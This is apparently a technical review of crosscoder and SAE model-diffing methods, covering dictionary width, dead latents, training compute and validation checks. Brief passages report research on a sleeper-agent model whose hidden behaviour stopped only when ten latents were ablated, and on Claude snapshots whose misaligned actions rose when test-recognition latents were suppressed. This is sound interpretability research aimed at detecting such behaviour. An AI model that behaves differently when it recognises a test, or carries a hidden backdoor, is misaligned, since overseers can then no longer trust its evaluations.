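Kassem and colleagues chose an expansion factor of 5 to make training and inspection efficient. They describe their dictionaries as having about 17,000 to 20,000 latents, but the two for models trained on false documents had 10,240. A factor of 5 then implies a residual stream width of 2,048, which matches Llama 3.2 1B, not the 8B model they name.

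### What more width buys

A wider dictionary can represent rarer concepts. Suppose a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the 10,000th most common concept occurs half as often as the 5,000th. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 73,728 latents would then let it represent concepts 4.5 times as rare.

Dictionary width could matter more for differences than for shared concepts, because a concept exclusive to one model has to occur about twice as often as a shared one for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it. Doubling the width would roughly offset this under the same assumption about concept frequencies. Real concepts may not follow that assumption, and they also differ in how much reconstruction error they remove.

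Extra latents could probably capture more information. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents and found that, over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the model's behaviour than the part they reconstructed. They did not test whether a wider dictionary would recover the missing part.

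Widening the dictionary leaves less training for each latent. Minder and colleagues processed 400 million activation pairs, so their average BatchTopK latent was active about 540,000 times. Jiralerspong and Bricken processed about half as many pairs with a wider dictionary, which gives an average of about 310,000 activations per latent. Both averages are ample, but a latent for a rare concept is active far less often. Kumar's backdoor experiment had only about eight training tokens per latent, compared with more than 5,000 in the Gemma runs, and changing the loss is unlikely to make up for so little data.

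### Why wide dictionaries split concepts

Extra latents can also split a concept that a smaller dictionary would represent with one latent. For example, a fine-tuned model might give harmful advice about finance, medicine and sports, and represent each kind along a slightly different direction. If each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their average, one broad latent along that average captures 0.8², or 64%, of the squared length in each case, while three specific latents capture all of it.

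Both solutions use only one active latent per token, so BatchTopK doesn't discourage the split. The split uses two more dictionary entries, which a wide dictionary has room for.

Splitting may be useful, because the more specific latents give more detail about what the model learned. But it makes counts hard to compare between widths. One new concept that splits into six latents adds six to the chat-only total, which is another reason the larger count in the wider Gemma crosscoder doesn't necessarily mean more differences. Splitting can also fill the top of a ranked list with variants of one finding and push an unrelated finding so far down that readers miss it.

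Describing every latent also takes more work as the dictionary widens. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment for automated interpretation, or nearly four per latent. If the ranking is trustworthy, describing only the few thousand highest-ranked latents avoids most of these queries.

### The test of expansion factors 5 and 32

Kassem and colleagues retrained Delta-Crosscoder with an expansion factor of 32, which gave about 114,000 latents. The relative decoder norms again clustered around 0.5 with a small right tail. The smaller dictionary usually had one or two latents that controlled the behaviour, while the larger one had about six related latents associated with distinct harmful behaviours. Each of these had a causal effect in steering.

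They conclude that the method is not sensitive to dictionary size. The result shows that the main finding can survive a large increase in width and that some of the extra latents split it, but the result is weaker evidence about everything else.

A dictionary of 114,000 latents with an expansion factor of 32 implies a residual stream of about 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Since the latents concerned harmful behaviours, the test probably used one of the Qwen models trained on harmful advice. Every crosscoder design had already succeeded on those models, so the Llama models would have been a harder test.

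The appendix does not report explained variance or the fraction of dead latents for the larger dictionary. It also does not show how well the standard procedure would have worked, since examining only the three highest-ranked latents could have missed three of the six.

A comparison with earlier work also weakly suggests that the smaller dictionary merged concepts. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the main latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with known "persona" directions, which correspond to character traits, whereas that work had found latents with similarities approaching 0.4. Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour, which fits its broad effect in steering. However, the two studies differed in more than dictionary width.

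No published study seems to vary width alone for a base model and its chat version. Minder and colleagues say they cannot make claims about the effect of width. The two L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B differ in too many other settings to isolate that effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken varied dictionary size alone, but only in synthetic data. The expansion factor of 32 used for chat-tuning is therefore a convention that has worked.

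### How a latent dies

BatchTopK sets every latent outside the selection to zero, and a latent with zero activation cannot learn. Write ε_base and ε_chat for the two reconstruction errors on a token. For squared error, the gradient for latent j's base decoder is

−2 f_j ε_base

and the chat decoder's gradient has the same form. If f_j is 0, both are 0. The encoder's gradient has to pass through the same activation, so it is blocked too. A latent that misses the selection on every token in a batch therefore gets no update from the reconstruction loss.

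Luck early in training matters because training improves the latents that BatchTopK selects, which tends to raise their scores on similar tokens. Their decoders can also grow longer, which raises their scores further because BatchTopK doesn't penalize length. Latents that aren't selected stay unchanged, so their scores fall behind.

At a fixed k, the average number of activations per latent in each training step rises with batch size and falls with dictionary width. With a k of 200, a batch of 2,048 tokens and 131,072 latents, each latent averages about 3.1 activations per step. With the same k, a batch of 4,096 tokens and 20,480 latents, the average is 40. Wide dictionaries should therefore have more dead latents unless something compensates.

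Latents can also die under an L1 penalty. The penalty pushes down the activation of every active latent, and if a latent doesn't reduce the error enough to offset this, its encoder output eventually becomes negative on all tokens. ReLU then blocks the gradient in the same way.

### What counts as dead

Kassem and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated on any of the last 10 million training tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken also use a threshold of 10 million consecutive tokens. Minder and colleagues call a latent dead if it has no activation, or barely any, on their validation set.

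A rare latent can look dead if it is measured on too little text. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token window. The chance is the same for a latent that fires on one token in a million, measured on a sample of 1 million tokens. Comparisons of dead fractions should therefore use the same number of tokens, drawn from the same mixture of text.

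Minder and colleagues exclude dead latents from their statistics, which is good practice partly because they start each latent with the same weights for both models. A latent that never learns therefore keeps a Δnorm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 1, and would look like a perfect shared latent in the histogram.

### Published dead fractions

In the 131,072-latent crosscoders for Llama and Qwen, 5.6% of latents were dead with the standard design and 5.0% with the DFC, compared with 7.8% in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. The dead fractions from Kassem and colleagues, shown in the next table, varied far more.

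| Fine-tuned model | Width | BatchTopK, k = 200 | Designated shared | Delta-Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful advice (three models) | 20,480 | 14–16% | 17–18% | 8–9% |
| Qwen, dangerous sports advice | 17,920 | 13% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen, hidden preference for cats | 17,920 | 8% | 9% | 64% |
| Gemma, secret word game | 17,920 | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Llama, false documents (two models) | 10,240 | 57% | 52–53% | 56% |

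The narrowest dictionaries had the largest share of dead latents under BatchTopK, and the widest crosscoders had the smallest. Width isn't the main cause of these differences. In the two models trained on false documents, more than half of the latents died in all three designs, so the cause is more likely something the runs shared, such as the model, the initialization or activation scaling.

Both groups trained standard crosscoders on 8B models with a k of 200, an initial decoder length of 0.4, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, nearly the same weight on the auxiliary loss and about 205 million activation pairs. The dictionary with 131,072 latents still had a much lower dead fraction than the ones with 20,480. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a higher k and lowered it, a step that Kassem and colleagues do not list among their settings. That may explain the gap, but the models, data and batch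 sizes also differed.

Kassem and colleagues say that Delta-Crosscoder does not increase the number of dead latents. Compared with BatchTopK at k = 200, this is true for six of the eight models, but not for the two Qwen models. The crosscoder for the cat model had only about 6,400 live latents, but these included the one that affected the model's answers about favourite animals. A high dead fraction may therefore mean that the crosscoder has too little capacity, but it does not by itself invalidate a finding.

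Explained variance can improve even as latents die. On the Qwen sports model, raising k to 400 improved reconstruction but killed most of the latents, and the average surviving latent went from being active on one token in 78 to one in 16. Latents that are active so often are less likely to represent a single narrow concept, so this dictionary was probably worse overall.

### Initial directions and lengths

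Minder and colleagues initialize the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, so each latent initially writes along the direction it reads. When a latent is active, the token's activations already point partly along that direction, so the latent's first contribution has roughly the right sign. If the two directions were unrelated, that contribution would be mostly noise, and training might reduce the error fastest by switching the latent off.

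They also initialize the crosscoder with the same weights for both models. This suits a base model and its fine-tuned version, because most concepts should have nearly the same direction in both. Any difference between a latent's two decoder vectors must then come from training the crosscoder. They report no comparison with separate random initializations.

Minder and colleagues recommend tuning the initial length of the vectors, but the three values they use, which range from 0.05 to 1.0, look arbitrary.

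A simple calculation partly explains them. If the encoder and decoder vectors both have length s, a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to s². The number of latents active at the start also matters. In an untrained L1 crosscoder, about half of all latents are active on any token, since a random direction is equally likely to give a positive or negative value, while BatchTopK allows only k.

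| Crosscoder | Initial length s | Active latents per token at the start | Active latents × s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 | 0.05 | about 36,900 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK | 0.3 | 1,000 | 90 |

The products are almost equal, although the values of s² differ by a factor of up to 400. They are only a rough measure of the reconstruction's size, because BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents and the models have different widths. Still, they show why a value of s cannot simply be carried over from one crosscoder to another. An L1 crosscoder for Gemma initialized with s = 1.0 would produce reconstructions roughly 30 times too long, and the first updates would have to be very large to correct this.

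Other groups' settings fit less closely. If Jiralerspong and Bricken also began with a transposed encoder, their length of 0.4 and initial k of 1,000 give 160. This falls to 80 because they average the two encoders' outputs instead of adding them. The same calculation gives about 16 for Kassem and colleagues. Kissane and colleagues used a length of 0.08 with an L1 penalty, which gives about 52, and thought the length might be worth tuning more carefully.

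One starting point is to halve the initial length when raising the initial k fourfold. Nobody has tested this rule, but it can be checked on one batch by confirming that the first reconstructions are not longer than the activations they are meant to match.

### Annealing k

Minder and colleagues trained their Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder with a k that fell from 1,000 to 200 over 5,000 steps, and recommend this to prevent dead latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same schedule with a linear decrease:

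k(t) = 1,000 − 0.16t, for the first 5,000 steps

In their setup, this raises the number of places per latent in the first batch from 3.1 to 15.6. More latents receive updates while their directions are still nearly random, so fewer depend on chance early in training.

The length of the annealing schedule also fits their definition of a dead latent. At 2,048 tokens per step, 10 million tokens take 4,883 steps, and no latents can be identified as dead for the auxiliary loss before then. Annealing protects latents for almost exactly this period. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, the first dead latents could be identified after 2,441 steps, so a shorter schedule might be enough.

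Neither group reports a run with the same settings but no annealing. Annealing is still easy to recommend, since it affects only 5% of a 100,000-step run and is consistent with the evidence from synthetic SAEs that lowering k is safer than raising it. The fixed threshold that later replaces BatchTopK should come only from batches after k has reached its final value, because earlier batches admit much weaker activations.

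### The auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss gives dead latents something to learn from. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who take the method from Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on SAEs, calculate it in five steps:

1. Subtract the crosscoder's reconstruction from the activations to get the error e.
2. List the latents that are currently dead.
3. Apply the dead latents' encoders to e and keep the k_aux latents with the highest values.
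4. Use their decoders to form a reconstruction ê of the error.
5. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the training loss.

The dead latents therefore learn what the live ones leave out. If one of them learns a recurring pattern, the ordinary selection may begin to include it.

Minder and colleagues give typical values of 512 for k_aux and 1/32 for α, and apply the loss to both models' errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken set α to 0.03 and also give k_aux as 512, but they list it as 1,744 in their settings for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek. That is exactly half the average width of the two residual streams, so their code may calculate k_aux from the widths. Anyone copying the recipe should check which value the code uses.

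They estimate that the loss adds about 10% to the computation. When the loss occasionally produced invalid numbers, they set it to zero for that step so that training could continue.

Kassem and colleagues also list an auxiliary weight of 1/32, but between 8% and 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents still died, so the auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee that latents stay alive. When thousands of latents are dead, those outside the selected k_aux still receive no gradient. A revived latent is also excluded from the auxiliary loss after a single activation, until it has gone another 10 million tokens without activating. In a run of 50,000 steps with batches of 4,096, a latent can go through this cycle about 20 times at most.

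No published crosscoder study compares training with and without the auxiliary loss. It is cheap enough to include anyway.

### Choosing a width

For a base model and its chat version, an expansion factor of 32 is a reasonable default if there is enough compute. For a narrow fine-tune with Delta-Crosscoder, an expansion factor of 5 is better supported, since the method succeeded on all ten models at that width.

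A more careful approach is to train dictionaries with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on the same text, with the same k, and count the chat-specific latents in each. Near-duplicates, such as two latents with similar decoder directions that respond to variants of the same request, should count once. If the widest dictionary adds only dead latents and duplicates, the money is better spent on more text or a second layer. Training two seeds per width would be ideal, because a rare concept can appear in one run but not another.

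### Reading the training log

This table combines the published advice with inferences from the runs above. Nobody has tested it as a procedure, so it is best to change one setting at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The first reconstructions are much longer than the activations | The initial vectors are too long for the number of active latents | Reduce the initial length |
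| Explained variance stays near zero in the early steps | The initial vectors may be too short | Increase the initial length |
| Many latents never activate in the first few thousand steps | Too few places per latent early on | Anneal k from 1,000, with an initial length of 0.3 to 0.4 |
| The dead fraction keeps rising despite the auxiliary loss | k is unsuitable, or the dictionary is too wide for the text | Try another k, usually a lower one, then a narrower dictionary |
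| More than half the latents die under every sparsity design | A problem common to all the runs | Check activation scaling and initialization |
| Explained variance is good, but few latents are alive | A small set of very active latents does most of the work | Lower k and compare how often the live latents activate |
| The loss becomes invalid | Numerical instability in the auxiliary loss | Set the auxiliary loss to zero for that step |
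| Few latents are dead in training, but many are on validation text | The validation sample is too small or has a different mixture | Measure both on 10 million tokens of the same mixture |
| L0 is well above k after training | The threshold includes batches from the annealing period | Recalculate it from later batches |
| The highest-ranked latents are near-duplicates | The dictionary has split one concept | Group the duplicates, then consider a narrower dictionary |

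## Compute, memory and storage for larger models

The width of a crosscoder also largely determines the resources needed to train it. Most of the published evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so anyone comparing larger models has to estimate the resources needed and judge which findings will apply to them.

### Parameters and training memory

A crosscoder's two encoder and two decoder matrices each hold a vector of length d for every latent, where d is the width of the residual stream. With an expansion factor of e, the dictionary has e·d latents, and the four matrices together have

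4 × (e·d) × d = 4ed² parameters

For Gemma 2 2B, this is 4 × 32 × 2,304², or 0.68 billion. The biases add very little.

In ordinary 32-bit training, each parameter needs 16 bytes of GPU memory: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The table shows the resulting memory use for an expansion factor of 32.

| | d = 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | d = 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B) | d = 8,192 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
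|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 73,728 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Parameters | 0.68 billion | 2.1 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | 11 GB | 34 GB | 137 GB |
| One 32-bit array of latent activations, batch of 4,096 | 1.2 GB | 2.1 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Disk space for 200M tokens from both models, at 16 bits | 1.8 TB | 3.3 TB | 6.6 TB |

Doubling d quadruples the training memory but only doubles the disk space. Training also keeps several arrays of latent activations in memory at once, such as those before and after BatchTopK selection.

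If 20 GB of an 80 GB GPU is set aside for these arrays and other overhead, an expansion factor of 32 fits for models with d up to about 5,400. For wider models, the simplest fix is a smaller expansion factor. At d = 8,192, a factor of 14 needs 60 GB and gives about 115,000 latents, more than Minder and colleagues used for Gemma. Delta-Crosscoder's factor of 5 would need only 21 GB at the same width. A larger model probably represents more concepts, so the same number of latents would cover a smaller share of them, but nobody has measured how quickly the dictionary needs to grow with model size.

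### Measured budgets

Two groups have published enough detail to check these estimates. The table gives GPU-hours for one crosscoder, on H100s unless marked otherwise.

| Step | Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations from both models | 16 | 40–48 | about 72 |
| Training | 10 (A100) | 25–30 (A100) | about 24 |
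| Latent Scaling | 6 | 15–18 | not reported |
| Collecting the most strongly activating examples | 6 | 15–18 | not reported |

The middle column is based on Minder and colleagues' statement that costs were 150–200% higher for the 8B model, or 2.5 to 3 times as high. This agrees well with the parameter counts, which are a little over three times as high for both the crosscoder and the language model.

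Jiralerspong and Bricken used more GPU-hours for collection even though they needed only 100 million pairs of activations, half as many as in the Gemma runs. They had three GPUs for about 24 hours, but the GPUs may not have been busy the whole time. Matching text between two tokenizers also adds work that comparing a base model with its chat version doesn't require.

Minder and colleagues estimate that their whole study took about 180 GPU-hours, which looks too low. By their figures, a pair of small models with one L1 and one BatchTopK crosscoder takes about 60 GPU-hours, even without the KL experiments. Three such pairs would account for all 180, but the study covered five pairs, including the 8B models. Their figures for individual steps are a better basis for budgeting a similar study than the total.

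Both training runs were also much slower than the hardware allows. Training takes about five arithmetic operations per parameter for each pair of activations. For the Gemma crosscoder and 400 million pairs, this comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 at its peak 16-bit speed could do these in 1.2 hours, but the run took 10. An H100 at peak speed could do the Llama and Qwen run in about 0.6 hours, but it took 24. Neither group breaks down the time. No real program reaches peak speed, but gaps this large suggest that the bottleneck was something other than arithmetic, such as loading data or finding the highest scores in each batch.

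Scaling up the Gemma figures to a 70B model gives about 430 H100-hours to collect activations from both models and 126 A100-hours to train one crosscoder. These are rough extrapolations from an inefficient run, and a well-optimized pipeline could be several times more efficient. Collection compute grows faster than training compute because larger language models are deeper as well as wider, while a crosscoder for one layer only gets wider. Stopping each forward pass at the recorded layer saves almost half the collection compute when that layer is in the middle of the model.

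### Caching activations or generating them during training

A practitioner can save the activations to disk before training (caching) or run both language models while training the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken cached theirs, and Minder and colleagues list activation collection as a separate step, which suggests they did too. Kissane and colleagues generated activations during training and kept only a buffer of them in memory. No published crosscoder study seems to compare the two approaches.

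Caching activations reduces the GPU memory needed during training. The script can load the base model, save its activations, unload it and then do the same for the chat model, so neither model takes up memory while the crosscoder trains. Without a cache, both models have to stay loaded. At 16 bits per weight, two 8B models take 32 GB and the crosscoder takes another 34 GB, which leaves only 14 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else. Two 70B models take 280 GB, about twice as much as a crosscoder for models of that size.

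Caching also greatly reduces the compute needed for repeat runs. Training six crosscoders on Gemma (three widths with two seeds each), with two passes over the text per run, would take 6 × 2 × 16 = 192 H100-hours if the activations were generated each time. Generating them once and caching them would take 16. Training all six from one stream of activations would take 32, but all six would have to fit in memory together. At 70B, collecting the activations once might take hundreds of GPU-hours, so avoiding a repeat easily justifies 6.6 TB of disk space.

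A cache also allows thorough shuffling, but reading it in random order can be slow. The Gemma run would need about 11,000 random reads per second to process 400 million pairs in 10 hours. A good local SSD can sustain this rate, but a network drive may not. Shuffling once when writing the cache avoids random reads, because training can then read the files in order at only about 100 MB per second.

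When activations are generated during training, the size of the buffer limits how well they can be shuffled. A buffer of a million activation pairs takes 9 GB at d = 2,304 and 33 GB at d = 8,192, but the pairs come from only about 1,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A random batch of 4,096 pairs would then contain about four tokens from each sequence, making it far more varied than a batch drawn without shuffling but less varied than one from a fully shuffled cache.

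The main drawback of a cache is that changing the text, the chat template or the layer means collecting the activations again. Generating activations during training is therefore better for early experiments with the template, and also when disk space is scarce. Saving each token's ID and position with its activations adds only a few gigabytes for 200 million tokens, and makes it possible to exclude first tokens later, or measure how often a latent is active on template tokens, without rerunning the models.

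### Splitting a crosscoder across GPUs

A full-width crosscoder for a 70B model needs 137 GB, so it doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU. The best evidence that this size is practical comes from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which used a crosscoder to compare 32 checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. That crosscoder had only 32,768 latents, but with an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint it had 8.6 billion parameters, the same number as in the last column of the first table.

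Ge and colleagues divided the checkpoints among the GPUs. Each GPU holds the encoders and decoders for its own checkpoints and calculates their contribution to every latent's activation. The GPUs then add up these contributions, so all have the same latent activations, and each reconstructs its own checkpoints' activations. Each GPU also reads only its own checkpoints' activations from disk, which matters because a full cache for their 800 million tokens would take about 210 TB.

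This method is less suitable for comparing two models. It can use at most two GPUs, one for each model, and each would need 69 GB of memory before storing any batch activations. The GPUs would also have to exchange a lot of data, because they sum their contributions to every latent on every token.

Alternatively, each GPU can hold a share of the latents, with their encoders and decoders for both models. The GPUs then add up reconstructions instead of latent activations, so they exchange 2d numbers per token instead of e·d. With an expansion factor of 32, that is a sixteenth as much data, or about 0.27 GB instead of 4.3 GB for a batch of 4,096 at d = 8,192. For Ge and colleagues, who had 32 checkpoints and an expansion factor of 8, splitting the latents across GPUs would have required exchanging four times as much data.

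Splitting the latents across GPUs is more complicated with BatchTopK, which ranks all latents together. The GPUs must use a common cut-off, because taking a separate top k on each GPU would change the sparsity rule. No published study reports splitting a two-model crosscoder this way, so the expected advantage is based only on calculation.

### Lower precision and sparse kernels

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained in mixed precision with bf16, a 16-bit number format, and used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate values instead of storing them. Mixed precision speeds up arithmetic and can halve the memory used by the batch activations. But it usually keeps the weights and Adam's averages at 32 bits, so it does little to reduce the 16 bytes per parameter.

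Keeping everything in bf16 would halve the memory to 69 GB at d = 8,192, but rounding could erase small updates. A decoder vector of length 1 in Gemma has entries of about 0.02, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so any update smaller than 0.00006 is lost. At the usual learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an Adam step typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.0001, so many updates would be lost, and more would be lost as the learning rate falls. This could be particularly harmful when a crosscoder's two decoders start with the same weights, because small real differences between the models might never appear. Nobody has tested the effect, but the risk is a good reason to keep the weights at 32 bits.

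Activations on disk are less sensitive to rounding, because the errors don't build up from step to step. Storing them at 16 bits changes each value by at most 0.4%. An 8-bit format would halve the disk space, but its rounding could hide the small differences that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

Sparse kernels are GPU programs that skip multiplications by zero. When 100 of 73,728 latents are active on a token, almost all of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Lindsey and colleagues note that kernels like those Gao and colleagues developed for SAEs would greatly reduce the decoder's computation, but their compute comparisons assume a simpler implementation. In principle, only the encoder's forward calculation, about a fifth of the arithmetic in a training step, has to cover every latent.

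The measured budgets suggest a smaller gain in practice. If a run spends most of its time waiting for data, cutting the arithmetic to a fifth will hardly shorten the run. It makes sense to time a few hundred training steps, with and without data loading, before writing or installing special kernels.

### The largest published crosscoder

The largest published crosscoder for a model and its fine-tuned version seems to be the one Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, which has 1 million latents. They don't disclose the width of the residual stream, the number of training tokens or the compute, so outsiders can't work out how much compute and memory it needed. If the residual stream were only 4,096 dimensions wide, the crosscoder would still have 16 billion parameters and need 262 GB of memory for 32-bit training.

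The run shows that training at this size is feasible, but it is weak evidence that the results are accurate, because it used the L1 penalty and nobody has published Latent Scaling ratios for its thousands of exclusive latents.

Among runs with published settings, the largest comparisons of a base model and its chat version use Llama 3.1 8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken also studied GPT-OSS-20B, but they compared it with a model from a different developer. That crosscoder was slightly smaller than the one they trained on two 8B models, because GPT-OSS-20B's residual stream has only 2,880 dimensions. A language model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the resources a crosscoder for it will need.

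### What Anthropic discloses about production models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes model diffing on a production model with an SAE instead of a crosscoder. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then looked for the latents whose average activation changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. The card identifies one latent by the number 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million latents.

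Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation rose most on tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Anthropic then suppressed these and other directions related to recognizing a test. On one set of 100 prompts, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, though it was 5% or less for most directions. Suppressing ten random latents produced no misaligned actions. The SAE had therefore found a change that affected behaviour in a model much larger than those in most crosscoder studies.

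In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, Anthropic again used SAE latents. Staff examined the ten latents that increased most between several checkpoints, and separately tracked a chosen set of latents during reinforcement learning. The diffing analyses in both cards compare stages of post-training, not a base model with the finished chat model. Anthropic's practice may have changed since.

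The cards do not explain the choice of an SAE, but a plausible reason is that it needs less compute and memory. An SAE has half as many parameters as a two-model crosscoder of the same width, and one SAE can be used on many snapshots. A crosscoder must be trained again for each pair or given an extra encoder and decoder for every snapshot. In a related test on the layers of an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large compute budgets, a crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

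However, an SAE trained on one snapshot may have no latent for a concept that exists only in another. A stable average reconstruction error is some evidence against this problem, but it could hide a rare new concept, just as a high FVE can hide the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

### Findings retested on larger models

Few of the findings on small models have been repeated at 8B or above.

| Finding | First tested on | Test on a larger model |
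|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK gives fewer false chat-only latents than L1 | Gemma 2 2B | Held on Llama 3.1 8B |
| BatchTopK reconstructs better at a similar L0 | Gemma 2 2B | Held on Llama 3.1 8B |
| In a BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with a higher Δnorm matter more for chat behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | None published |
| About 40% of chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens | Gemma 2 2B | None published |
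| Reserving latents helps to find exclusive concepts | Synthetic data | Some support at 8B, but only for models from different developers |

BatchTopK had a higher rate of false latents at 8B than for Gemma. This might be because a lack of compute limited Latent Scaling to a smaller text sample, or because BatchTopK works less well on larger models. Repeating the test on as much text as for Gemma would take an estimated 15–18 H100-hours, much less than training another crosscoder. Minder and colleagues also say they cannot make definite claims about whether latents in larger models are interpretable or affect behaviour.

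Some problems at 8B involved training settings rather than memory or disk space. The BatchTopK crosscoder needed a shorter initial decoder length to converge, and Minder and colleagues annealed k to prevent dead latents. Ge and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for Pythia 6.9B, a fifth of the rate they used for the 160M version. Settings from a small model are therefore only a starting point for a larger one. A pilot of a few thousand steps on the larger model would reveal most convergence problems using a few percent of a full run's compute.

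## Checking the result and comparing it with simpler methods

A crosscoder that trains smoothly can still produce a misleading list of differences between the models, whatever their size. It makes sense to run the checks that take little compute first, because a bad result in one of them makes the later ones hard to interpret.

### The order of checks

| Check | What to expect with BatchTopK | What a bad result suggests |
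|---|---|---|
| 1. FVE for each model and type of text | Above 80%, and nearly equal for the two models | Low for one model: unequal activation scaling. Low for one type of text: too little of it in training |
| 2. L0 on held-out text | Close to k | A poorly estimated threshold |
| 3. Dead fraction | About 5% in the best published runs | Too much width for the text, or a fault in initialization or scaling |
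| 4. Δnorm histogram | One peak near 0.5, few latents at the ends | Shifted peak: activation scaling. Tall peaks at both ends: false exclusive latents |
| 5. Latent Scaling on the top-ranked latents | Low ratios for most chat-only latents | The base model also has the concept |
| 6. Top-activating examples | One theme that is easy to describe | Merged concepts, or padding and first tokens left in the data |
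| 7. Automated interpretability score | Similar for latents with high and low ratios | A vague description, or a latent with no single meaning |
| 8. Steering | A specific change that a random latent does not cause | The latent accompanies the behaviour without causing it, or the vector has the wrong scale |

The first three checks need one pass over held-out text, and the histogram needs only the decoder weights.

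A high average FVE can hide poor reconstruction on the tokens that matter most. Suppose template tokens make up 5% of the text, and the crosscoder explains 40% of the variance there and 89% elsewhere. If the variance per token is the same in both groups, the overall FVE is still 86.6%, even though the chat-only latents that depend on template tokens would be unreliable.

Small differences in FVE mean little. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder explained 86.2% of the variance in the base model's activations on training text and 88.1% on held-out text, so the choice of text, or the way a script averages over training, can apparently shift the figure by about two points.

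If the histogram has peaks at both ends, the latents in the two peaks are worth comparing. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the interpretable latents exclusive to a base model and those exclusive to its assistant version responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. When the same subjects appear in both peaks, the crosscoder has probably split shared concepts in two.

In Latent Scaling, a latent with a negative base coefficient gets a ratio below zero, which would put it at the top of a list sorted by chat-specificity. Minder and colleagues removed these latents, which they think result from complex interactions between latents. Their L1 crosscoder had 46 negative values for the reconstruction and one for the error, and their BatchTopK crosscoder had none. They also found that the ratios correlated strongly with how much each scaled latent reduced the squared error in the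 two models.

### Reading, scoring and steering the candidates

Examining only the strongest activations can make a latent look narrower than it is. Minder and colleagues therefore sampled text from five bands of activation strength, wrote a hypothesis and tested it on their own prompts. Their latent for personal questions reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it responds mainly to questions about the model, not to fear in general. Their stereotype latent reached 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people but stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb, so it is not a general detector of harmful requests. Testing such pairs of prompts takes little effort and often corrects a first guess.

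Automated scoring extends this to thousands of latents. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent from 30 activating examples, ten each from the weakest, middle and strongest thirds. The score measured how well that description separated 30 new activating examples from text on similar subjects where the latent was inactive. Using similar subjects makes the test harder, because a description like "medical text" might pick out a latent's examples from random web pages but not from other medical text.

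A latent can have a good interpretability score without being specific to the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with high and low Latent Scaling ratios were about equally interpretable. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest ratios were much less interpretable than the rest, so a group of uninterpretable "chat-only" latents in that crosscoder is a warning sign that they may not be specific to the chat model.

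Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour by adding its vector to a model's activations or subtracting it. A thorough test does both in the fine-tuned model, adds the vector in the base model, and repeats all three steps with a random latent's vector scaled to the same length. The base model test shows whether that model's later layers can already use the vector. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the vector of the main latent for harmful advice made the base model misbehave too, so fine-tuning had probably activated an existing ability.

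If subtracting a latent fails to suppress a behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the latent is not involved. Kassem and colleagues could induce misbehaviour more easily than they could suppress it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) used an SAE on a sleeper agent and found that setting one latent to zero did not stop the hidden behaviour, but setting the ten most similar latents to zero did.

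Reading the whole reply is also important. When Minder and colleagues used refusal latents to steer Gemma on a question about making cheese, the reply began with an objection but then gave instructions for making it.

### The KL patching test

All eight checks can succeed even if the dictionary misses most of what makes the chat model behave differently. Minder and colleagues measure this directly by trying to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's:

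1. Take 512 user requests and have the chat model answer them.
2. Run both models on each conversation up to layer 13, and calculate the crosscoder's latent activations.
3. Choose a set S of latents and add their chat contributions to the base activation: h_S = h_base + Σ_{j∈S} f_j d_j,chat
4. Feed h_S into the remaining layers of the chat model.
5. Calculate the KL divergence between the resulting next-token prediction and the chat model's true prediction, and average it over the tokens.

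The share of the gap that the latents close is

1 − (KL with S added) / (KL with nothing added)

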